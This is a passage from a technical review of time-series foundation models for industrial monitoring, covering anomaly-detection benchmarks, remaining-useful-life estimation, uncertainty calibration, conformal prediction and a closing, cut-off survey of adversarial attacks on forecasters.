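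A change within the window remains visible. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) generated windows of 128 readings in which the mean or the variance changed halfway, a trend ran throughout, or nothing changed. They trained a linear classifier to identify the type of change from the embeddings. The largest changes in the mean were about three to eight standard deviations, strong enough to detect with simple summary statistics. As the changes became weaker, Chronos-2's embeddings remained the most informative, followed by MOMENT's. With TOTEM's embeddings, the classifier soon confused small changes in the mean with no change.

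Chronos-2 therefore encodes such changes, but someone has to train a classifier to read them out. Choi and colleagues trained theirs on labelled artificial examples. The information is also temporary, because 5.7 days after a step in bearing temperature, a 5.7-day input window contains only the new level.

*When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* (Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke, 2026) provides the broadest evidence against detecting anomalies by forecast or reconstruction error. It tested MOMENT, Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and IBM's TSPulse in various sizes and with various window lengths. None of the five families did significantly better than two one-line formulas: the variance in a moving window, and the squared difference between neighbouring readings. The second formula is the squared error of a forecast that repeats the last reading. The paper concludes that anomalies are not consistently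 harder to forecast or reconstruct, which undermines the assumption behind both methods.

### Turbofans, pump sounds and building meters

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) compares pretrained models with small models fitted to healthy data. The main test used C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated records of 100 turbofan engines run to failure, with 21 sensor channels read once per flight cycle. Wen and Chen cut the records into windows of 30 cycles and counted a window as high-risk if it ended within 30 cycles of failure. They split the engines into five groups, fitted the models on 512 healthy windows from four groups and tested them on the fifth.

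The best fitted model was TCN-AE, a small convolutional autoencoder. Isolation Forest, an older method that flags points that random splits easily separate from the rest, came close. Wen and Chen used MOMENT without training it further.

| Test | Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbofans | TCN-AE | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.775 | 0.824 |
| Turbofans | Isolation Forest | 0.952 | 0.887 | 0.766 | 0.813 |
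| Turbofans | MOMENT, reconstruction | 0.731 | 0.308 | 0.259 | 0.079 |
| Pump sounds | One-class SVM | 0.694 | 0.728 | 0.633 | 0.591 |
| Pump sounds | MOMENT, reconstruction | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.749 | 0.133 |
| Building meters | LightGBM | 0.704 | 0.164 | 0.065 | 0.356 |
| Building meters | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.724 | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.629 |
| Building meters | Chronos-T5 tiny | 0.722 | 0.146 | 0.039 | 0.636 |

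MOMENT would be of little use on the turbofans, despite its AUROC of 0.731. About 17% of the windows are high-risk, so guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.17, compared with MOMENT's 0.308. The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of the training scores. Precision and recall imply that both MOMENT and TCN-AE raised false alarms on about 5% of the healthy windows. At that rate, TCN-AE caught 82% of the high-risk windows and MOMENT caught 8%.

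An Isolation Forest on MOMENT's embeddings did even worse, with an AUROC of about 0.64. Changing the definition of high-risk to 15, 20 or 40 cycles before failure did not change the models' ranking. Wen and Chen did not investigate why MOMENT did so badly, but scaling is a plausible reason. Wear slowly shifts the sensor levels over an engine's life. The fitted models could use those levels because their readings were scaled against healthy engines, but MOMENT rescales each 30-cycle window, which removes them.

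The pump test used sound recordings with factory noise. Wen and Chen converted each recording into the loudness of 32 frequency bands over time, fitted the models on 160 recordings of healthy pumps and tested them on 320 others, half of them abnormal. MOMENT did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 0.5 on both summary measures. The best fitted model, a one-class SVM that draws a boundary around the healthy data, was not good either. Frequency bands are probably an unfamiliar kind of input for MOMENT, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary sensor channels.

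Wen and Chen tested models on electricity readings from 12 buildings. The data contain no labelled equipment faults, so they inserted artificial events such as spikes, drifts and flat stretches. TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest forecast error and the highest AUROC, but LightGBM, a fitted decision-tree model, had a slightly higher AUPRC, so better forecasts did not clearly improve detection. At the chosen threshold, about 24 of every 25 TimesFM alarms were false. Spikes and drops were fairly easy to detect, but every model did poorly on stuck values, flat stretches, delayed responses and distorted daily cycles.

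This test was also easier for the models than a real plant would be. Wen and Chen changed the values that the models had to forecast but left the input windows clean. In a running system, the faulty readings enter the window one step later and begin to pull the forecast towards the fault. The test omits this effect, so its results on gradual drift are probably too favourable.

The fitted models also need far less computing. On the same graphics card, TCN-AE took 0.29 milliseconds to score one window and MOMENT took 13.4. For a batch of 16 windows, the times were 0.27 and 50 milliseconds. The saved TCN-AE model takes up 13.8 kilobytes, about one ten-thousandth of MOMENT's 138 megabytes. MOMENT is fast enough for a pump with one reading a minute, but the difference matters more on a small controller next to the machine, or for vibration sensors with thousands of readings a second.

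Wen and Chen tested only frozen or zero-shot models, and mostly small ones: the small MOMENT, the tiny version of the original Chronos, and a TimesFM with 200 million parameters. Fine-tuning, a larger MOMENT or Chronos-2 might have done better. But the study weakens the usual argument for a pretrained model, which is that a plant lacks the data to train its own. The small models trained from scratch needed only 512 healthy windows, and a pretrained detector also needs healthy data to set its threshold.

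### Control systems, a wind turbine, a milling machine and a drilling rig

Long-lasting faults are a problem because they can fill a model's input window with abnormal data. *On the Application of Time-Series Foundation Models for Detecting Long-Context Anomalies*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested two pretrained models on data from three industrial control systems. The models performed poorly on long anomalies, which are common in attacks on such systems.

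The proposed remedy, Forecast Fallback, replaces suspicious readings in the window with the model's own earlier forecasts. The model then keeps forecasting from normal-looking data, so the residual stays large for as long as the fault lasts. This raised the AUROC by between 0.1 and 0.45. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the case with the largest gain must have started at 0.55 or below, which is at best slightly better than guessing.

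Forecast Fallback probably has drawbacks. If an operator moves a pump to a new load, the filter may reject the new readings and keep the alarm on until someone resets it. Forecasts built on earlier forecasts also become less accurate with time. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations per step may be too gradual for the filter to ever detect.

Baranov and colleagues used the residuals of several forecasters on four channels to look for a real fault in a wind turbine monitored by GE Vernova. The data cover two and a half years at one reading every ten minutes, with abnormal behaviour from 31 March to 30 May 2024. Repeating the last reading as the forecast gave the best F1 for detecting this period, at 0.533. Cisco's time-series foundation model scored 0.286 and Chronos-2 scored 0.105.

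These scores rest on very few events. They are consistent with the last-value forecast finding the period in all four channels with seven false alarms, and Chronos-2 finding it in one channel with 14 false alarms. Chronos-2 also received only 40 readings, less than seven hours of history. The last-value forecast's average F1 was 0.54 in the main comparison but 0.17 in a later check of different horizons, even though both scores are for forecasts one step ahead. Baranov and colleagues do not explain the difference.

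A method that makes no forecast showed the fault clearly. Baranov and colleagues grouped the values from the first quarter of each channel's record into 100 clusters and measured how far later readings lay from the nearest cluster. The distance rose during the abnormal period, most in one channel. Because this method compares readings with a fixed, early reference, it keeps the absolute level that window scaling removes.

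They also compared detectors on a larger set of 12 benchmark datasets, including spacecraft telemetry and server metrics. AER, a network trained for anomaly detection on each signal, had an average F1 of 0.72, against 0.53 for zero-shot Chronos-2, and scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets. As Baranov and colleagues point out, this compares a trained detector with an untrained one, but a plant has to choose between the same two options.

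Some forecasts are too inaccurate for their residuals to help detect faults. *A comparison of open time-series foundation models for industrial manufacturing applications* (Calisir and Leszek, 2026) evaluates forecasts of spindle current, which reflects tool wear, in a computer-controlled milling machine. Using only past current, zero-shot Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 4.98, compared with 4.85 for always forecasting the average. The paper did not test fault detection, but a residual from such a forecast would show little more than how far the current is from its average.

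When Calisir and Leszek added the planned speeds and other machine settings as inputs, Chronos-2's error fell to 4.35, and fine-tuning lowered it to 4.09. CatBoost, a decision-tree method, had an error of 2.93 with the same settings. A detector needs the machine's program as input when that program determines most of the machine's movements, and a simpler model may use it better.

The strongest evidence so far for pretrained detectors comes from drilling. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling*, also from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested Chronos-2 and Toto against small networks on two signals that can warn of a stuck pipe, the load on the rig's hook (hookload) and the torque on the drill string. Chronos-2 had the highest F1 on both. Fine-tuning it on drilling data improved torque detection substantially but hookload detection only a little. A network with 5 million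 parameters nearly matched Chronos-2, which has 120 million, on torque and ran much faster, but it did worse on hookload.

Two years earlier, *When Larger Isn't Better* (2024) found that small convolutional networks beat large models, including the original Chronos, at classifying drilling data. The newer result may reflect progress from Chronos to Chronos-2, but the tasks also differed, since the earlier study classified stretches of data and the later one used forecasts.

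### Estimating how long a machine will last

Remaining useful life is the time until a machine's next failure. *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (El-Ghoussani, De Vita et al., 2026) estimates it for two types of Nokia device, one with 87 sensor channels and the other with 51. Hourly readings pass through a frozen Chronos-2, and a small network trained with failure dates from repair logs converts the resulting embeddings into a number of days. The paper's other models were trained on the same data without Chronos-2.

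With only five hours of readings, the mean error was 44 days for the first device type and 64 for the second, compared with 88 and 95 days for the best competing models. Much of the gain seems to come from the embeddings, because even a linear formula applied to them had an error of 60 days on the first type. Extending the window from 5 to 80 readings roughly halved the error on the first type, after which it levelled off. The competing models gained little from the extra history.

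The improvement is smaller for large errors, which matter most when a crew relies on the estimate to schedule a repair. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, fell from 98 to 81 days (18%) on the first device type and from 94 to 85 days (10%) on the second. El-Ghoussani and colleagues don't report how often the estimate was too long, which is the dangerous kind of error.

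The test design also limits how well the result applies to a new machine. The researchers split the data by date, so the same device, and even the same upcoming failure, could appear in both training and test data. They also left out readings with no later failure on record, although a working system would receive many such readings before anyone knew when, or whether, the device would fail. They give the number of samples (297,345 and 119,364) but not the number of failures, which is a better measure of the amount of evidence. Still, the competing models were tested under the same conditions, so the study is reasonable evidence that Chronos-2's embeddings contain useful information about wear when past failures are available for training.

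### Scoring rules that inflate results

Accuracy is easy to misread, because a detector that never sounds an alarm is right whenever the machine is healthy. *Time Series Foundational Models* (Shyalika, Bagga and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% accuracy for a model adapted from GPT-2 on data from a paper mill, but the model's recall was 4%, its precision 1% and its F1 0.02.

A less obvious problem is point adjustment, a rule that counts every reading in a faulty stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. Suppose a record of 10,000 readings contains a single fault 1,000 readings long, and a detector flags 1% of the readings at random. It flags about 10 faulty readings and 90 healthy ones, so its F1 before adjustment is about 0.02. At least one flag almost certainly falls within the fault, so point adjustment counts all 1,000 faulty readings as detected. Precision becomes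 1,000 out of 1,090, recall becomes 100%, and F1 rises to 0.96.

Researchers often combine this rule with the "best" F1, for which they choose the threshold after looking at the test labels, something no plant can do before a fault has happened. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) scored several detectors by both adjusted best F1 and VUS-ROC, a variant of AUROC that tolerates small timing errors. On one heart-signal series, a reduced version of MOMENT had a perfect adjusted F1 of 1.00 but a VUS-ROC of only 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

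Baranov and colleagues also used a lenient rule for the wind turbine, counting any overlap between an alarm and the abnormal period as a detection. An alarm on 30 May would earn full credit for a fault that began on 31 March. They computed a score only once every 100 readings, so even a perfect detector could raise an alarm almost 17 hours after a fault began.

Engineers who compare detectors should fix the threshold on healthy data before the test and count each fault once, however long it lasts. For each fault, they should report the time between the first alarm and the breakdown, since an alarm an hour before a bearing seizes may allow a safe shutdown but not a planned repair. They should also report the number of false alarms per machine per week, because operators who receive 72 a day will soon ignore every alarm.

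## Can their stated uncertainty be trusted?

The better models' stated probabilities are usually within about five percentage points of the observed frequencies when averaged over many short-term forecasts. Errors are larger at certain hours, at certain forecast values and further into the future, and a few models produce intervals that are far too narrow. Corrections fitted to past data remove a good part of the average error but much less of these larger errors. Most tests cover only probabilities between 10% and 90%, so they don't show whether the models are reliable enough for alarms on one-in-a-thousand events.

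### Four ways to express uncertainty

If a model forecasts a bearing temperature of 60 °C, the operator also needs to know whether 66 °C would be unusual. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) groups models by how they represent the uncertainty in their forecasts.

| Representation | Output for each future step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | the parameters of a formula, such as the centre and width of a bell curve | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.1, Toto 1.0 |
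| Binned values | a probability for each of many small ranges | original Chronos, TabPFN-TS |
| Direct quantiles | the values at a fixed list of probability levels | Chronos-2, TimesFM, TiRex, Moirai 2.0 |
| Sampled paths | many possible futures, drawn at random | Sundial, TimeDiT |

Software can turn any of these into a 90% interval, which runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile. For a bell curve centred on 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a formula gives 56.7 to 63.3 °C. With bins, the software adds up the probabilities from the lowest bin and marks the ends of the interval where the total reaches 5% and 95%. A quantile model outputs the two values directly if they are among the quantiles it predicts. With 100 sampled paths, the software sorts the values for that step and takes roughly the fifth and the 95th.

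The choice of output layer can affect how well a model's uncertainty is calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) attached different output layers to the same five pretrained networks. The normal distribution gave intervals that were too wide, while quantiles, the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution and a mixture of several distributions were all similarly well calibrated.

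Most of these outputs describe each future step separately, which is not enough for some questions. Suppose an operator wants to know whether the bearing will pass 80 °C at any of the next 12 readings, and the model gives each reading a 5% chance. The overall chance is 5% if the readings always rise and fall together, but 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, if they are independent. Separate quantiles would be the same in both cases. Sampled paths can answer the question if the model has learned how the steps depend on each other. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that builds linked paths from separate step forecasts, using how strongly neighbouring readings in the context window resemble each other.

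### How averages hide errors

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. Calibrated 90% intervals have a coverage of 90%. If coverage is lower, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident, and if it is higher, the model is underconfident.

Researchers usually test individual quantiles. Let p_h(q) be the share of outcomes at or below the predicted q quantile at forecast step h. A calibrated model has p_h(q) = q, so 90% of outcomes fall at or below its 0.9 quantile. For a forecast of H steps, there are two ways to summarise the error at level q:

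pooled error = | (1/H) · Σ p_h(q) − q |

step-by-step error = (1/H) · Σ | p_h(q) − q |

The sums run over all steps, and researchers then average the result over the levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. In the pooled version, errors in opposite directions cancel before the absolute value is taken. For example, if a model's 90% intervals cover 100% of outcomes at step one and 80% at step two, the pooled coverage is exactly 90% even though each step is off by 10 points.

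A low pooled error can hide large errors at particular hours. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of 0.008, which looks almost perfect. But its coverage rose and fell with the time of day and was off by up to 38 percentage points at single hours, and its step-by-step error was 0.098. A plant that runs by day and idles at night could easily produce the same pattern.

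Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. On hourly air pollution data, the same model had a pooled error of only 0.015, but 26% of outcomes fell below the 0.1 quantile among the fifth of forecasts with the highest predicted values, compared with 2% among the fifth with the lowest. A stricter measure captures these errors by comparing coverage with the stated level among forecasts that predict similar values, then averaging the absolute errors. This conditional error is never smaller than the step-by-step error.

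Idle machines can distort all three measures. If the flow through an idle pump is always exactly zero, a perfect forecast puts every quantile at zero, and every outcome counts as at or below the 0.1 quantile. The apparent error at that level is 90 percentage points, although the forecast is right. An engineer should leave out hours when the machine was off, or score them separately.

A useful forecast needs narrow intervals as well as good calibration. A model that always outputs a bearing's temperature range over the past year can be perfectly calibrated and still give no sign that the bearing is heating up. The best intervals are as narrow as possible while keeping the stated coverage.

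### Two studies that seem to disagree

Adler and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion. They tested five models that output quantiles (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, reported crimes and patent filings. They compared these models with N-BEATS and the classical statistical method ARIMA, both fitted to each dataset.

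On the five datasets other than patents, the pretrained models had pooled errors of 0.012 to 0.077, compared with 0.061 to 0.121 for N-BEATS and 0.131 to 0.204 for ARIMA. To check for overconfidence, Adler and colleagues subtracted actual coverage from stated coverage and averaged the difference over several intervals. On the same five datasets, the pretrained models' actual coverage ranged from 6 points above the stated level to 10 points below it on average, so they weren't consistently over- or underconfident. On patents, all the models were overconfident, and the pretrained ones had pooled errors of 0.154 to 0.259.

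The comparison with ARIMA is doubtful. On pure random noise, where a fitted ARIMA model should be almost perfectly calibrated, its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, which suggests the test computed them incorrectly. The comparison with N-BEATS looks more reliable, though that network was trained on only about 700 readings per series.

The later study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration*, tested 14 models zero-shot on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. The table shows seven of the models.

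| Model | Output | Pooled error | Step-by-step error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | density | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Original Chronos, base size | bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
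| Sundial | sampled paths | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Across all 14 models, the step-by-step error was about 40% larger than the pooled error. Sundial was severely overconfident, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Drawing 500 sample paths instead of 100 hardly changed its errors, so the cause is the model rather than the number of samples.

Part of the increase from one column to the next is due to chance, because coverage at a single step is calculated from fewer forecasts than pooled coverage. Still, the gap between pooled and step-by-step error was statistically significant for 82% of the model-dataset pairs that the researchers could test. Chance plays a larger part in the last column, where it explains well over half of Chronos-2's increase from step-by-step to conditional error.

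The two studies found similar pooled errors for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which appear in both. The errors from Adler and colleagues average 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt over their six datasets, close to the 0.050 and 0.051 in the later study. The later results look worse mainly because the researchers also used stricter measures and included Sundial and the original Chronos, which Adler and colleagues left out. The later study had no conventional baselines, so it does not test the finding that pretrained models are better calibrated than fitted ones.

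Both studies also found that calibration worsens further into the future. Adler and colleagues tested forecasts of 256 steps. Some models have to feed their own forecasts back in as input to reach that length, and all of these were overconfident. Feeding back only the median leaves the uncertainty about it out of the next block of the forecast. Feeding back random samples in many parallel runs, as Toto 1.0 does, gave better calibration than following each quantile separately, but it takes more computing. TiRex and YingLong, which don't feed forecasts back, tended to do better still. In the later study, the average error at the worst step rose from 0.130 on short forecasts to 0.297 on long ones, which averaged 737 steps.

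A leaderboard's probabilistic score can't replace these measurements, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss, a common probabilistic score, although its intervals were far too wide. Neither study focused on machines. GIFT-Eval mostly covers energy, traffic, weather, sales and cloud computing, so plant operators have to measure calibration on their own equipment.

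### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Recalibration corrects the stated probabilities without changing the model. An engineer runs the model on past data and calculates the fraction of outcomes that fell below each predicted quantile. The software then relabels each quantile with that fraction.

On daily traffic data from Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered only 77% of outcomes. In the earliest part of the record, 5% of outcomes fell below the model's 0.021 quantile and 95% fell below its 0.975 quantile. Using these two quantiles as the ends of the interval, instead of 0.05 and 0.95, raised coverage on later data to 91%.

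*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested recalibration on 42 configurations with enough data. Where a series had more than one forecast window, the researchers fitted the correction to the earliest 20% of windows and tested it on the rest. The pooled error fell by 37%, the step-by-step error by 19% and the conditional error by 15%. The pooled error fell by 51 to 62% for the original Chronos, Sundial and TimesFM, and by 9 to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, which had less to correct. Recalibration is not a safe default, though, because it reduced the step-by-step error for only 62% of model-dataset pairs.

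Drawing the calibration windows at random from the whole record cut the pooled error by 67%, compared with 37% for older windows, probably because random windows represent the test period better. A plant has only past data, so 37% is the relevant figure. A correction fitted before an overhaul also may not suit the machine afterwards.

A single correction for all forecasts can't fix intervals that are too wide at some steps and too narrow at others. For the model whose 90% intervals cover 100% of outcomes at step one and 80% at step two, widening every interval can raise step two's coverage to 90%, but step one stays at 100%. Narrowing every interval can lower step one's coverage to 90%, but leaves step two at 80% or less. Either way, the coverage error averages at least five percentage points across the two steps.

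The study proves that, in general, relabelling quantiles can remove the pooled error completely but can't reduce the step-by-step error below half the original difference between the two. In the example, this difference is 10 points, so the minimum is five. On the hourly Seattle traffic data, where Moirai-Small's errors depended on the time of day, recalibration raised the step-by-step error on later data from 0.105 to 0.117.

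The obvious remedy is a separate correction for each forecast step, hour or operating state, but the study leaves such methods to future work. They need more data, because every group must contain enough past forecasts. A pump that runs at full load for two days a year would have very few forecasts from that state, where errors may matter most.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction builds an interval directly from a model's past errors. It works with any forecaster, including one that gives no uncertainty at all. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, applied its simplest form, split conformal prediction, to several pretrained models. For a 90% interval, the procedure is:

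1. Set aside n past forecasts that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the size of each error, |measured value − forecast|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

With 99 past forecasts, the interval uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 °C, a forecast of 60 °C gets an interval from 57 to 63 °C.

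The guarantee follows from ranking the new error by size with the 99 old ones. If each of the 100 errors is equally likely to hold any rank, the new one has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval contains the outcome with at least 90% probability. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, though a poor model gets wide intervals.

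Conformal prediction assumes that errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them in time would not change their joint probability. Plant data break this assumption because neighbouring errors resemble each other, and because wear, repairs and load changes alter the typical error size. If the errors double after such a change, an interval of ±3 °C stays the same until larger errors enter the calibration data.

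A pretrained model suits this method because it needs no training data from the site, so nearly all of the site's history can go into calibration. Even so, coverage often fell short of the target when Achour and colleagues tested the method on hourly data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. With a year of history, the 90% intervals for the next three days covered 82% of outcomes for the original Chronos, 84% for Chronos-Bolt, 87% for the first TimesFM and 83% for TimesFM 2.0. They attribute the shortfall to the data violating the method's assumption of exchangeability.

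With only three months of history, the coverage was 87 to 89%. The difference from the test with more history probably comes from which days each test covered, rather than from any harm done by older data, because the intervals were almost equally wide in both tests. Each figure is based on 20 forecast periods, so a few unusual days can shift it by several points.

Achour and colleagues also used intervals of the same width for every step of a forecast. Errors usually grow the further ahead a model forecasts, so the intervals were probably too wide for the first hours and too narrow for the last, which the average coverage does not show. Calibrating each step on its own past errors avoids this. The software package *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) does so for several methods.

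### Adaptive versions and what they still guarantee

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the intervals after each outcome. The software keeps a working miss rate a, which starts at the target of 0.1 for a 90% interval, and updates it with the rule

new a = old a + γ · (0.1 − m),

where m is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval. A hit raises a by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

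This version doesn't assume the data are exchangeable. When a falls below zero, the interval includes every possible value and can't miss, so a rises again. Because a can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the share of misses must approach the target rate in the long run. In this example, the rule limits the share of misses over the first 2,400 forecasts to about 10.9%, however the machine behaves.

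| Method | What changes over time | Guarantee for a 90% interval | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | nothing in the method | at least 90% probability of coverage | exchangeable errors |
| Weighted conformal | nothing, though recent errors can count for more | a limited shortfall below 90% | weights fixed in advance; the shortfall is small only if conditions change little |
| Adaptive conformal | the working miss rate | 90% coverage in the long run | one-step forecasts |
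| PID control | the width of the interval | 90% coverage in the long run at each step | errors within a fixed range and a strong enough correction for past misses |

Wang and Girolimetto point out that none of these guarantees applies to every moment, every stretch of time or the whole forecast path. Long-run coverage of 90% allows 100 misses in 1,000 hours, and many of them can occur while a machine is failing.

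Their test on electricity prices in New South Wales illustrates this, although the forecasts came from the market operator, not from a pretrained model. Over about 2,400 forecasts per step, five conformal methods covered 89 to 91% of outcomes on average, but coverage within windows of 100 forecasts, or 25 hours, fluctuated appreciably. Adaptation didn't improve the average either. The plain split method covered 90.5% and had the best overall score, which rewards narrow intervals and few misses.

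Adaptation is also a hazard for fault detection. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a bearing's temperature leaves the adaptive interval, and a fault pushes the temperature outside permanently. With the settings above, each miss lowers a by 0.0045, so a drops below zero after 23 misses in a row, and the interval then includes every temperature. At one reading a minute, the alarm would stop within 23 minutes while the bearing was still overheating. An alarm based on such intervals should stay active until someone resets it, and the updates should pause in the meantime.

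Another approach is to calibrate on similar situations instead of recent ones. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Jin, 2026) looks up past cases that resemble the present one, takes their forecast errors, then scales the interval to reach the target coverage. The method reached that target in every setting tested, with fewer severe misses. It would suit a pump whose forecast errors depend on its load, but the first run at a new load has no similar case to draw on.

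There is little evidence yet on how adaptive methods work with pretrained models. Xie and colleagues reviewed work up to April 2026 and found that the adaptive methods for forecast intervals had not yet been evaluated on these models. One exception in the related task of anomaly detection is a detector by Martinez Gil and colleagues, which learns from past predictions how to weight past errors when it sets its false-alarm rate.

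### Why rare events need more than the usual quantiles

The main results of both calibration studies cover the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. Chronos-2's highest quantile is 0.99. At one reading a minute, even a perfectly calibrated alarm set at that quantile would sound about 14 times a day on a healthy machine. An alarm that sounds on only one in a thousand healthy readings needs the 0.999 quantile, which the model doesn't output.

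An engineer could extrapolate to more extreme quantiles, but the result depends on an assumption about the shape of the tails, which the central quantiles can hardly test. Suppose the median forecast is 60 °C and the 0.9 quantile is 62.6 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 0.999 quantile is about 66 °C. If they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values, it is about 76 °C. Both distributions have the same 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, but alarm thresholds set at their 0.999 quantiles would differ by about 10 °C.

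Adler and colleagues assessed the tails separately, but only at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, and they suggest 0.001 and 0.999 for future work. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* tested four models further into the tails than 0.1 and 0.9. At the 0.01 quantile, the average error was 0.133 for the small original Chronos and 0.154 for Sundial, so roughly 14 to 16% of outcomes fell below a value that only 1% should. For Chronos-2 and Moirai-Base, the error was 0.010. That is as large as the probability itself, although the researchers take these two models' smaller errors in the tails as a good sign. An event with a stated chance of 1% might happen 2% of the time, which would double the number of alarms.

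Recalibration on the central quantiles doesn't solve this and can make it worse. When the researchers fitted their main method, isotonic regression, to the levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and applied it to the 0.99 quantile, the average error rose from 0.053 to 0.106. Isotonic regression keeps its correction constant outside the range it was fitted on, so it treats the 0.99 quantile like the 0.9 quantile. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, extrapolated better, cutting the error to 0.027. Fitting isotonic regression to the outer levels as well reduced the error to 0.017, which is still larger than the share of outcomes that should lie above this quantile (0.01).

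The number of past errors limits the coverage that conformal prediction can usefully guarantee. For a 99.9% interval, step 4 of the procedure takes the error at position 0.999 × (n + 1), which exists only if n is at least 999. With exactly 999 past errors, the interval's width depends on the largest one, so one odd reading can determine it. With fewer, the only interval that keeps the guarantee includes every possible value. Sampled paths have a similar problem, since 100 paths will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-thousand event.

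At one reading a minute, a plant collects 999 errors in under 17 hours, but they aren't independent and may all come from one load, one product and one day's weather. The engineer therefore needs healthy data from every operating state in which the alarm will run. Where such data don't exist, a fixed limit from the manufacturer's temperature rating is a better alarm threshold than an extrapolated quantile.

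## Can an attacker steer them by altering sensor readings?

Yes, an attacker can steer these models, at least in laboratory tests on those released up to early 2025. Researchers with full access to a model have made its forecasts many times worse by altering recent readings, and they could push some models' forecasts towards a shape they chose. But these tests let the attacker change readings freely, whereas in a plant a false reading has to agree with the other instruments. There seem to be no published attacks of this kind on Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 or Moirai 2.0.

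An attacker can search for the readings on which the model does worst, including ones that an accidental sensor fault would be very unlikely to produce. A forecast interval calibrated on past errors offers no protection against such readings.

### Who could alter readings, and why

An attacker with physical access to a machine can tamper with its sensors. An intruder on the network can change values between the sensor and the control room, and one who reaches the plant's database can rewrite months of records at once. Attackers can also target inputs that come from outside the plant. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) models an attack on the external inputs to a grid operator's load forecast. The operator uses the false forecast to plan how to restore power after an outage, and the plan fails under the real load.

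Altered training records can also insert a backdoor, so the model forecasts normally until a certain pattern appears in its input. *TimeGuard* (2026) and *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) propose defences for forecasting models. A plant that fine-tunes a pretrained model on its own records would also be exposed to this kind of attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can calculate how each reading affects the forecast. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes a black-box attack that pushes the forecast towards random noise and does not require the true future values.

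An attacker may try to cause any large error (an untargeted attack) or a particular false forecast (a targeted attack). The kind of harm depends on the direction of the error. According to *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), inflated load records can cause severe economic losses, while lowered ones raise the risk of brownouts. A temperature forecast that is too high may stop a healthy pump, and one that is too low may keep a failing pump running.

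### Attacks on six models

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on six models using eight datasets, including solar power, electricity use, transformer readings and road traffic. Each model received a window of 128 readings. The attacker could change a share r of them, each by at most ε times the variance of the window. When r was below 1, the attacker changed the latest readings. Both r and ε took the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, giving 16 combinations.

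The white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which way to nudge each reading to increase the error. It takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this 300 times. The main black-box attack, SimBA, tries random changes and keeps those that make the forecast worse. The measure of damage is

added error = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error,

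so a value of 1 means that the error doubled. The table shows the range across the eight datasets, after averaging over the 16 combinations.

| Model | Added error, white-box (PGD) | Added error, black-box (SimBA) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, 200 million parameters | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai, base size | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
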